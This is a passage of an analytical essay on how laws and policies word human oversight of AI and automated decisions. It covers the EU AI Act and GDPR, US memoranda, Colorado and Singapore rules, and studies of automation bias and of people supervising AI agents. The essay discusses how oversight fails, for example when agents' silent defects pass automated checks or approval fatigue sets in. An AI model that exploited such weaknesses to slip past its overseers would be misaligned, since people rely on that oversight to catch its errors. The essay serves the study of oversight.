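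The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the current article, the bank has to explain why it needs to automate a refusal that an employee could have decided. The 2017 guidelines accept that automation can sometimes be necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications. Under the proposal, automation could be "necessary" for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", so the bank would not have to show that a human decision was impossible.

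The explanatory text, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would require the bank to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. The bank would therefore compare automated solutions only with each other, not with a human decision-maker.

The Commission said it wanted "greater legal certainty", and it has a point. A person could make almost any decision if cost and delay didn't matter, so almost no decision would qualify for the exception under a strict test of necessity. But the proposal goes further than it needs to. The law could instead allow automation only when a human couldn't make the decision at a reasonable cost and speed. That would let the employer sort its applications by machine but might not let a small lender do the same. EDRi warned that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest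 safeguards. The EU's data protection bodies were milder and, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, wanted clarification to make the changes "both meaningful and legally sound".

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have gone back and forth. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that they had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, returned to the article and kept the traditional "right not to be subject to a decision" and the right to human intervention. However, its explanatory text still says that the possibility of a human making the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. Such text creates no duties, but courts use it to interpret the articles. A bank could cite it to argue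 that automation is necessary, even though the restored right sounds as strict as before.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). In the European Parliament, a joint draft report from June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and only then can the two sides agree on a text.

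Another part of the package could make token human review harder to prove by limiting people's right to request the data an organisation holds about them. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. Without these records, a driver would find it much harder to show that a human reviewer had simply clicked to approve an automated decision. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse this right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer might argue that this covers a driver gathering evidence for a dismissal case. The data protection bodies cautioned that another purpose should not automatically count as abuse, and the May draft instead requires the organisation to demonstrate "an abusive intention".

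## Human oversight in civilian AI rules

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. If a bank's loan officers read every file carefully, the article sets no rules for how they work with the scoring software. The EU's AI Act does cover that case, because it requires human oversight of certain systems whether or not a person makes the final decision.

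### The 2019 guidelines

The Act's vocabulary goes back to an expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018. The group's ethics guidelines of 2019 put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The European Commission lists three approaches that can achieve it: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The guidelines defined each as something people are able to do:

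- **In the loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **On the loop:** people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation.
- **In command:** people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and decide when and how to use it.

The group added that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, nobody could check every message a spam filter blocks, and most people would not want a stranger reading their mail.

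These definitions are looser than the ones in the weapons debate, where a system with a human in the loop waits for approval. The guidelines require only that somebody could intervene. A loan officer who can stop any refusal but never looks at one would be in the loop under the guidelines, and at most on the loop under Human Rights Watch's scheme. The group's definition of "on the loop" also counts intervention by engineers, who may have finished their work before the system assesses any applicants.

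"In command" was the newest term. Anderson and Fort found no published source for it before the 2019 guidelines, only a few online mentions from 2017 onwards, apart from its ordinary military use. They object that the term is general enough to cover almost any relation between people and AI. A bank director who chose the scoring software and could cancel the contract and an officer at the bank who sets aside one score are both in command. Still, the term added an option that the other two definitions leave out, not using the system at all, and the AI Act later took it up.

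The guidelines also called for more testing and stricter governance when humans were less able to oversee a system, other things being equal. But the guidelines were voluntary, so a company could reduce human oversight without adding the testing or governance.

### From the loop terms to "human oversight"

The European Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020. It dropped the loop terms and described four forms that oversight might take, with an example of each:

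1. A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect. For instance, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.
2. The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card application.
3. A person monitors the system and can intervene or switch it off in real time, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
4. Designers build in limits, so that the car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

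This was clearer than the loop terms because each example specified a decision and when human oversight would apply. The examples also suggested that some decisions deserve more protection than others, since decisions on benefits required prior human approval and those on credit cards only a later review. However, the white paper presented the four forms as illustrations, and none became a rule.

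Article 14 of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required "human oversight" and listed what overseers must be able to do. The proposal used neither the loop terms nor the four forms, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 kept that approach. Listing these abilities partly answers DiNapoli's complaint that the loop terms specify a person's position but not their knowledge or authority. The drawback is that nobody has to approve anything before it takes effect, except with one kind of biometric system.

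### Article 14 step by step

The article applies to "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank.

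The first paragraph of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The duty covers the interface because the paragraph adds "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A scoring program that displays only a number and a "confirm" button would be hard to defend.

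Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in proper use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the provider can foresee that busy officers will treat a score as a verdict, it has to plan for this.

The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". On a natural reading, a system that does more by itself needs stronger measures, though the paragraph gives no scale. The provider can build measures into the system, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a bank's system might block a refusal until someone has opened the applicant's file, or the manual might tell the bank to have someone open it.

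The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

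The entry on automation bias is unusual for a statute because it names a specific weakness of the people the law relies on. It applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, which is how many banks use scores. But the provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. A warning on the login screen might meet this requirement without changing how often anyone questions a score.

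The verb "enabled" works like "allow" in the US weapons directive, and Article 14 contains no duty to use the opportunity.

### What changed between the proposal and the law

Negotiators edited the text for three years. The largest changes to the human role are these:

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 law | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | "Fully" understand its capacities and limitations | "Properly" understand the "relevant" ones | Looser |
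| Anomalies | Detect and address them "as soon as possible" | Detect and address them | Looser |
| Strength of the measures | No general scale | "Commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context | Depends on the system |
| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar procedure | The same, ending in "a safe state" | Tighter |
| Biometric matches | Two people confirm | Two competent people confirm separately | Tighter |
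| Police, migration, border and asylum uses | No exception | Exception where a law finds the check disproportionate | Looser |
| The deployer's overseers | No rule on competence | Competence, training, authority and support | Tighter |

Replacing "fully" was sensible because nobody fully understands a large neural network, and a duty that no one can meet tends to become a formality. Losing "as soon as possible" matters more because it was the only phrase in the list about speed. Without it, an officer can take six months to notice that a program penalises parental leave and still count as having detected an anomaly.

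The safe-state requirement fixes a problem with stop buttons, which is that cutting the power to a surgical robot or a moving car may be more dangerous than letting it run for another second. For the bank, a safe state might mean that pending applications go to a person instead of being refused by default.

The edits probably helped hospitals that use AI-equipped machinery, but they may have left people whom the police have matched to a photograph worse off.

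### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human in the loop. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Because the paragraph specifies the decision, the number of people and the timing, an inspector can check the logs for two confirmations.

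Adding the word "separately" was useful because, under the 2021 wording, a junior officer could have confirmed a match after watching a superior do so. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, softens the rule a little by allowing one of the two people to be the system's operator and accepting an automatic log entry as a sufficient record of each check.

The two-person check has a large exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments most want remote identification in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A police force might therefore need only one person to check a match, if its national parliament so decided, while a shopping centre would still need two.

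Police do face other limits. When they search recorded footage for a suspect, they must ask a judge or an administrative authority for authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are making the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of a system used for these searches. The word "solely" also appears in data protection law, and in both places it is difficult to tell a real reviewer from a token one.

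### What the deployer owes

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them.

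The word "authority" excludes an employee who may only click "confirm". The European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 also exclude such an employee, but Article 26 does so in binding law. The word "support" could prove just as important. A well-trained officer who can overrule a score still can't oversee much with 90 seconds per file, and a court could reasonably hold that necessary support includes enough time. Article 26 doesn't specify this, and it preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the provider's measures. A bank will argue that this freedom covers staffing.

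As a further concession, banks fulfil the duty to monitor the system by following the existing internal governance rules in financial services law. They must still assign competent overseers.

In the loan example, the provider must give the bank a system that people can oversee. It has to explain that the score ignores the reasons for a fall in income, and give the officer a way to overrule it. The bank must assign an officer who is competent and free to do so. Neither article places a duty on the officer, who might not open the file, notice the parental leave or disagree with the software. Fines for providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so companies have a strong reason to put the required arrangements in place, but less reason to check whether they work.

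According to the privacy association IAPP, teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not their training, competence or support. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish law firm's commentary from In Principle, says the act is partly to blame because its aims are clear but the particular duties of organisations that use AI are much less so.

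Inspectors have a related problem with the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. A checklist is easy to apply, but oversight can pass it and still fail in practice. An experiment with real overseers, such as planting wrong scores among the right ones and counting how many the officers catch, would be more convincing, but it takes more work and its result may not carry over to another bank.

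### The technical standard

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For many providers, the standard on human oversight will therefore matter more day to day than Article 14 itself.

That standard is still a draft. The German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) came out on 7 August 2026, and the German public enquiry ran until 7 October. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approval before the system acts, although the part on biometric identification provides for technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed.

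The draft also has clauses on matters that Article 14 leaves open, such as reaction time, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. One clause covers testing for automation bias, separately from awareness of it. If the final version makes such tests mandatory, a warning on the login screen would no longer be enough for a provider that wants to rely on the standard.

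CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge of the standards, decided to let AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments going into the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. It speeds up the work, but critics of the draft may have to wait for changes, and a weak clause on automation bias could stay in force until the revision. The first standard to complete the process covers quality management and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own guideline on Article 14.

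### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, companies and member states had complained that key standards were not available, which left firms unsure how to demonstrate compliance. The EU therefore separated the AI part of the Digital Omnibus from the proposed GDPR changes and sped up its adoption. The AI part was signed on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

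Under the new dates given by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

The wording of Article 14 stayed the same, but the delay can exempt some systems for longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that listed systems on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank that buys a scoring program in November 2027 and doesn't modify it could use it for years without having to provide human oversight under the act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

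Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the provider's duties, because a provider has to design the product around those standards. They are a weaker reason to postpone the deployer's duties under Article 26, because a bank does not need a technical standard to choose a loan officer who knows the software and has the authority to overrule it.

### "Practicable" in two American memoranda

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Its main civilian rules on human oversight are memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. These bind federal agencies but not companies, and they exclude national security systems.

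Memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to identify the decisions in which AI could not act "without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". Where immediate human intervention was not feasible, they had to give the system a fail-safe that minimised the risk of significant harm.

The Trump administration replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. Agencies must now ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and provide a fail-safe "when practicable".

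The two memoranda use mostly the same words, but the 2024 text applies the qualifier about practicability to human intervention, while the 2025 text applies it to the fail-safe. Suppose software controls the gates of a dam and can open them faster than an operator can react. Under the 2024 text, the agency had to install a fail-safe, perhaps a mechanical limit on how far the gates open, because human intervention was impracticable. Under the 2025 text, the agency can leave out the fail-safe if that too is impracticable. It must still provide "suitable" oversight, but it doesn't have to list the decisions that the software may not take alone.

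| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions AI may not take alone | Agencies must identify them | No such duty |
| Fail-safe | Required where human intervention is not practicable | Required when practicable |
| Human review for affected people | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Where practicable, with exceptions | No such duty |

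The last row shows the clearest loss for the public. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human alternative, except in areas such as fraud detection and criminal investigations. Someone applying for a federal benefit could have asked for a person from the start, but under the 2025 text that applicant gets one only on appeal.

M-25-21 avoids one weakness of Article 22. A use of AI can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't escape the rules by adding an employee who just clicks to approve it. M-25-21 also merged two overlapping categories from the memo it replaced, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into one. That may make the rules easier to follow, which matters because thousands of officials have to apply them. Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

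### Human review in Colorado

Colorado went further than Washington by putting a duty on private companies. Its 2024 AI act covered "consequential" decisions in fields such as jobs, housing and lending. A person who received an adverse decision could appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". Companies could refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's best interest, for example if a delay might endanger the consumer's life.

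The phrase "technically feasible" probably left only a small loophole. If an employer's software rejects a job applicant, for example, a person can nearly always read the application. That may be slow and expensive, but it is still technically feasible.

The act never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law provides for meaningful human review and reconsideration of an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable.

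The word "meaningful" gives applicants a basis for objecting to a reviewer who just confirms the software's answer, which the 2024 wording did not, but "commercially reasonable" lets the company take cost into account. An employer that rejects 40,000 applicants a year without anyone looking at their applications could say that it cannot afford to reconsider more than a few. The effect will depend largely on how the state's attorney general interprets "commercially reasonable".

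### Approval at checkpoints for AI agents

All these rules suit a system that produces one output about one person. An AI agent, however, is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, for example reading invoices, querying a supplier and paying the bill. It may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. If a person has to approve each one, there is little point in using the agent, and the person will probably start to approve requests without reading them.

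Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to make humans "meaningfully accountable" and to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. It suggests requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and when an agent behaves unusually. It also warns about automation bias, and recommends making approval requests easy to understand and auditing whether human oversight still works.

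Of the civilian texts, this comes closest to Sheridan and Verplank's original idea of fixing the human role for a single decisive step. An engineer can build a rule like "a person approves every payment", and an auditor can test it. Choosing the steps is difficult. If an agent needs approval for payments above $1,000, it can make ten payments of $900 without approval, unless the organisation also limits the total. Irreversible actions are also hard to list in advance, because an email to a customer may turn out to be one.

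The framework is voluntary, and each organisation chooses its own checkpoints. Under ordinary law, companies in Singapore remain responsible for what their AI agents do, but they can let an agent pay every bill unsupervised without breaking any rule.

Article 14 is binding and will apply to an agent that does high-risk work, such as deciding on loans. It never required human approval of each step, so it can cover agents fairly easily. The abilities it lists for human overseers suit agents less well. A loan officer can reverse a score on a screen, but not a message the agent has already sent to the applicant's employer. For such steps, the ability to "override or reverse" is of little use unless the system pauses first, and a provider could argue that a pause was not "appropriate and proportionate".

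### The British call for humans to remain in control

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used much stronger language on 30 November 2026. In his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

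Burnham was talking about whether people can still direct the development of AI as a whole, which is a wider concern than a loan or a payment, and a list of checkpoints would not address it. But "humans must always keep control" does not specify which humans, over which decisions or by what means. A laboratory director who lets AI systems run their own research but keeps the power to shut them down could claim to comply.

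| Text | Human role | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 EU guidelines | In the loop, on the loop or in command | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Systems that people can effectively oversee, and competent overseers | Law with fines, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| M-25-21 | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Order to federal agencies, which the White House can replace |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Meaningful human review, to the extent commercially reasonable | State law from January 2027 |
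| Singapore's framework | Human approval at checkpoints | Voluntary |
| Burnham's call | Humans "must" always keep control | Political appeal |

The only absolute wording in the table is in a non-binding text. This is understandable, because a politician making an appeal doesn't have to work out who will staff the oversight or what it will cost, while legislators hear about both from the companies concerned. The compact could become more specific in negotiation, although the UN weapons talks suggest that agreement among many governments tends to make wording less specific. A British statute could set firmer duties, and a parliamentary committee asked for one in September. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

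## What people assigned to oversee machines manage to do

Burnham's call for humans to keep control of AI and every phrase discussed so far share the assumption that a person assigned to oversee a machine can do so. A law can require a bank to employ a competent loan officer with the authority to overrule a score, but it can't make the officer notice when the score is wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents with research on how people use these algorithms. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents are not a random sample, since ten concern American risk-scoring tools that Green picked partly because they were controversial.

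Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Some trust the software too much. Police officers in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Others override it for bad reasons. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the software's output sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. But Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

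Another objection is that oversight rules make poor software look safe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it can change some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to justify changing them.

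Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, agencies would have to justify it in writing and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, under Green's proposal. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chooses both the software and the reviewers. The proposal would suit a benefits office better than an army, which could hardly publish how often its operators fail to notice a wrong target, though it could report the figure to a legislature's defence committee.

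### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,016 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

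People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the people least familiar with AI and 22 per cent for the most familiar. But many participants had good reason to take advice. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they got an average of only 2.65 aircraft right, little better than guessing. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

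*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the first experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

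The cadets also made better use of information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested. People in the comparison group changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

This is encouraging evidence for training, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft to begin with, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were students answering a survey for a little course credit and were not in combat. Horowitz is also not a neutral party, because he oversaw the 2023 revision of the US weapons directive, which relies on trained operators.

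Both groups kept their own answer despite correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The figure is hard to interpret because some people may have been confident in their answer and, judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

### Professionals who knew the software was biased

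Results from people with no stake in a task may not carry over to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who gain by finishing quickly. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs.

Professionals can still fail as overseers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic"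 one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair program and the generic one. They seldom overruled the generic program, even though doing so could have helped, so their oversight did not prevent it from discriminating. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

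Money may explain part of this, since participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic program predicted performance more accurately. Real banks give loan officers similar incentives. In later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the software. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

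The professionals in this experiment followed the generic program even though they knew what was wrong with it, which raises doubts about the AI Act's reliance on awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, analyses that reliance.

### Errors that are easy and hard to see

Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that had to be detected by applying the rules on what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

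The loan officer has the same problem, because a misplaced digit in an applicant's income is much easier to spot than an error in how a score accounts for parental leave.

Half of the participants had to correct each figure they rejected, which led them to reject fewer. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also raised fewer false alarms. Still, a bank that makes officers justify every override in writing, but not every approval, will probably see fewer overrides. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, so an employer's choice of overseer may matter.

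### Supervising an AI agent

Supervisors of AI agents have to check a whole piece of work instead of a single figure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write short programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

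Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the misses with a valid rating. An organisation would therefore learn very little by asking its overseers whether they are sure.

Two results show that people can get better at this. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Success also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions turned out. Most overseers never get such feedback. A loan officer who wrongly confirms a refusal is unlikely to hear that the applicant would have repaid.

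The alertness that followed a visible failure seems to have worn off quickly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped people fix the defects they missed. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, so an auditor who measured oversight by counting clicks could easily give higher marks to people who missed the defect.

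Overseeing agents all day is probably harder than in these short sessions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Like the Carnegie Council essay, it also warns that automation erodes overseers' skills. Its remedies include interfaces that slow people down at important points, rotating overseers before their attention fades, and practice that preserves their skills. It is a position paper and doesn't test whether these remedies work.

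More accurate software may make human oversight worse, since supervisors have less reason to look for mistakes when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

People can still help agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance. People can supply preferences and context that the agent lacks, and can respond when requirements change. They seem to be better at this than at spotting hidden mistakes in finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks, so their results may understate what people contribute in ordinary work.

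### The Patriot, the *Vincennes* and Lavender

In 2003, the Patriot air defence system attacked two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the attacks partly to failures in its automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine errors, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

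How much of this was automation bias is debatable. The crews relied on a machine that was wrong, but Kahn and colleagues argue that if senior officers write standard procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers, not with a bias in the operator. On that view, the Patriot case reflects the army's procedures at least as much as its crews' judgment.

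People can also reject a machine's correct output, which can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule requiring a human decision did not protect the passengers, because the crew made the error.

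The most disputed recent case is Lavender, the software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Reviewers spent 20 seconds on each target and often checked only that the target was a man, according to an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. The Lieber Institute's article mentions a reported error rate of 10 per cent and tens of thousands of potential targets.

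The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the legal criteria. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think it likely that the reports of decisions within seconds were wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

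Outsiders can't settle this without the military's records. Both explanations could be true, since the confidence level commanders accept determines how many wrong names reach a reviewer, and the time available affects how many the reviewer can find.

### What 20 seconds per target would mean

If the reported figures are right, one person who spends 20 seconds on each proposed target can process 180 an hour. If 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong, 18 of those are errors. A reviewer who catches one error in five and never rejects a correct target would catch 3.6 errors an hour and approve 14.4, or about 115 in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

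The reviewer has approved 176.4 targets in that hour, and 8.2 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 10 per cent before the review. The catch rate of one in five is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate for Lavender. For comparison, the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed about two in five silent defects and had minutes to spend on each task.

Giving the reviewer five minutes per target would reduce the number reviewed to 12 an hour, and only about one error an hour would pass. But if the reviewer still caught one error in five, 8.2 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong, and fifteen such reviewers would let through as many errors an hour as the single fast one did. Extra time makes each approval safer only if the reviewer has something to check, such as the intelligence behind the name, and knows how to assess it.

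### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

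The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is a common example. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit her as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been in autonomous mode for nearly 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. No one could have reacted in that time, but the operator was supposed to watch the road throughout and, investigators found, had been looking at a phone. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator was partly to blame, but so was Uber for leaving one person to watch a car that rarely needed help.

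Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

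This argument is persuasive about the chief, but the detective is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Unlike a driver with 0.2 seconds to react, a detective can look for other evidence before an arrest. The idea works best where the overseer lacked the time, information or power to act. Without that condition, it could excuse people who had all three and neglected to act.

Wording that requires only human responsibility makes this outcome more likely, because it lets a state punish an operator for strikes by a munition that nobody could recall.

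### Wording that names the conditions

The evidence suggests that overseers need time, information, authority and training. It is weakest for time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent. But overseers must need some minimum amount of time. Stanislav Petrov had 30 minutes to decide whether the Soviet Union was under attack, according to the Carnegie Council essay, and could not have worked out in 20 seconds that the system had malfunctioned.

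Phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "control and human judgment" don't mention any of the four, though the clauses around them may.

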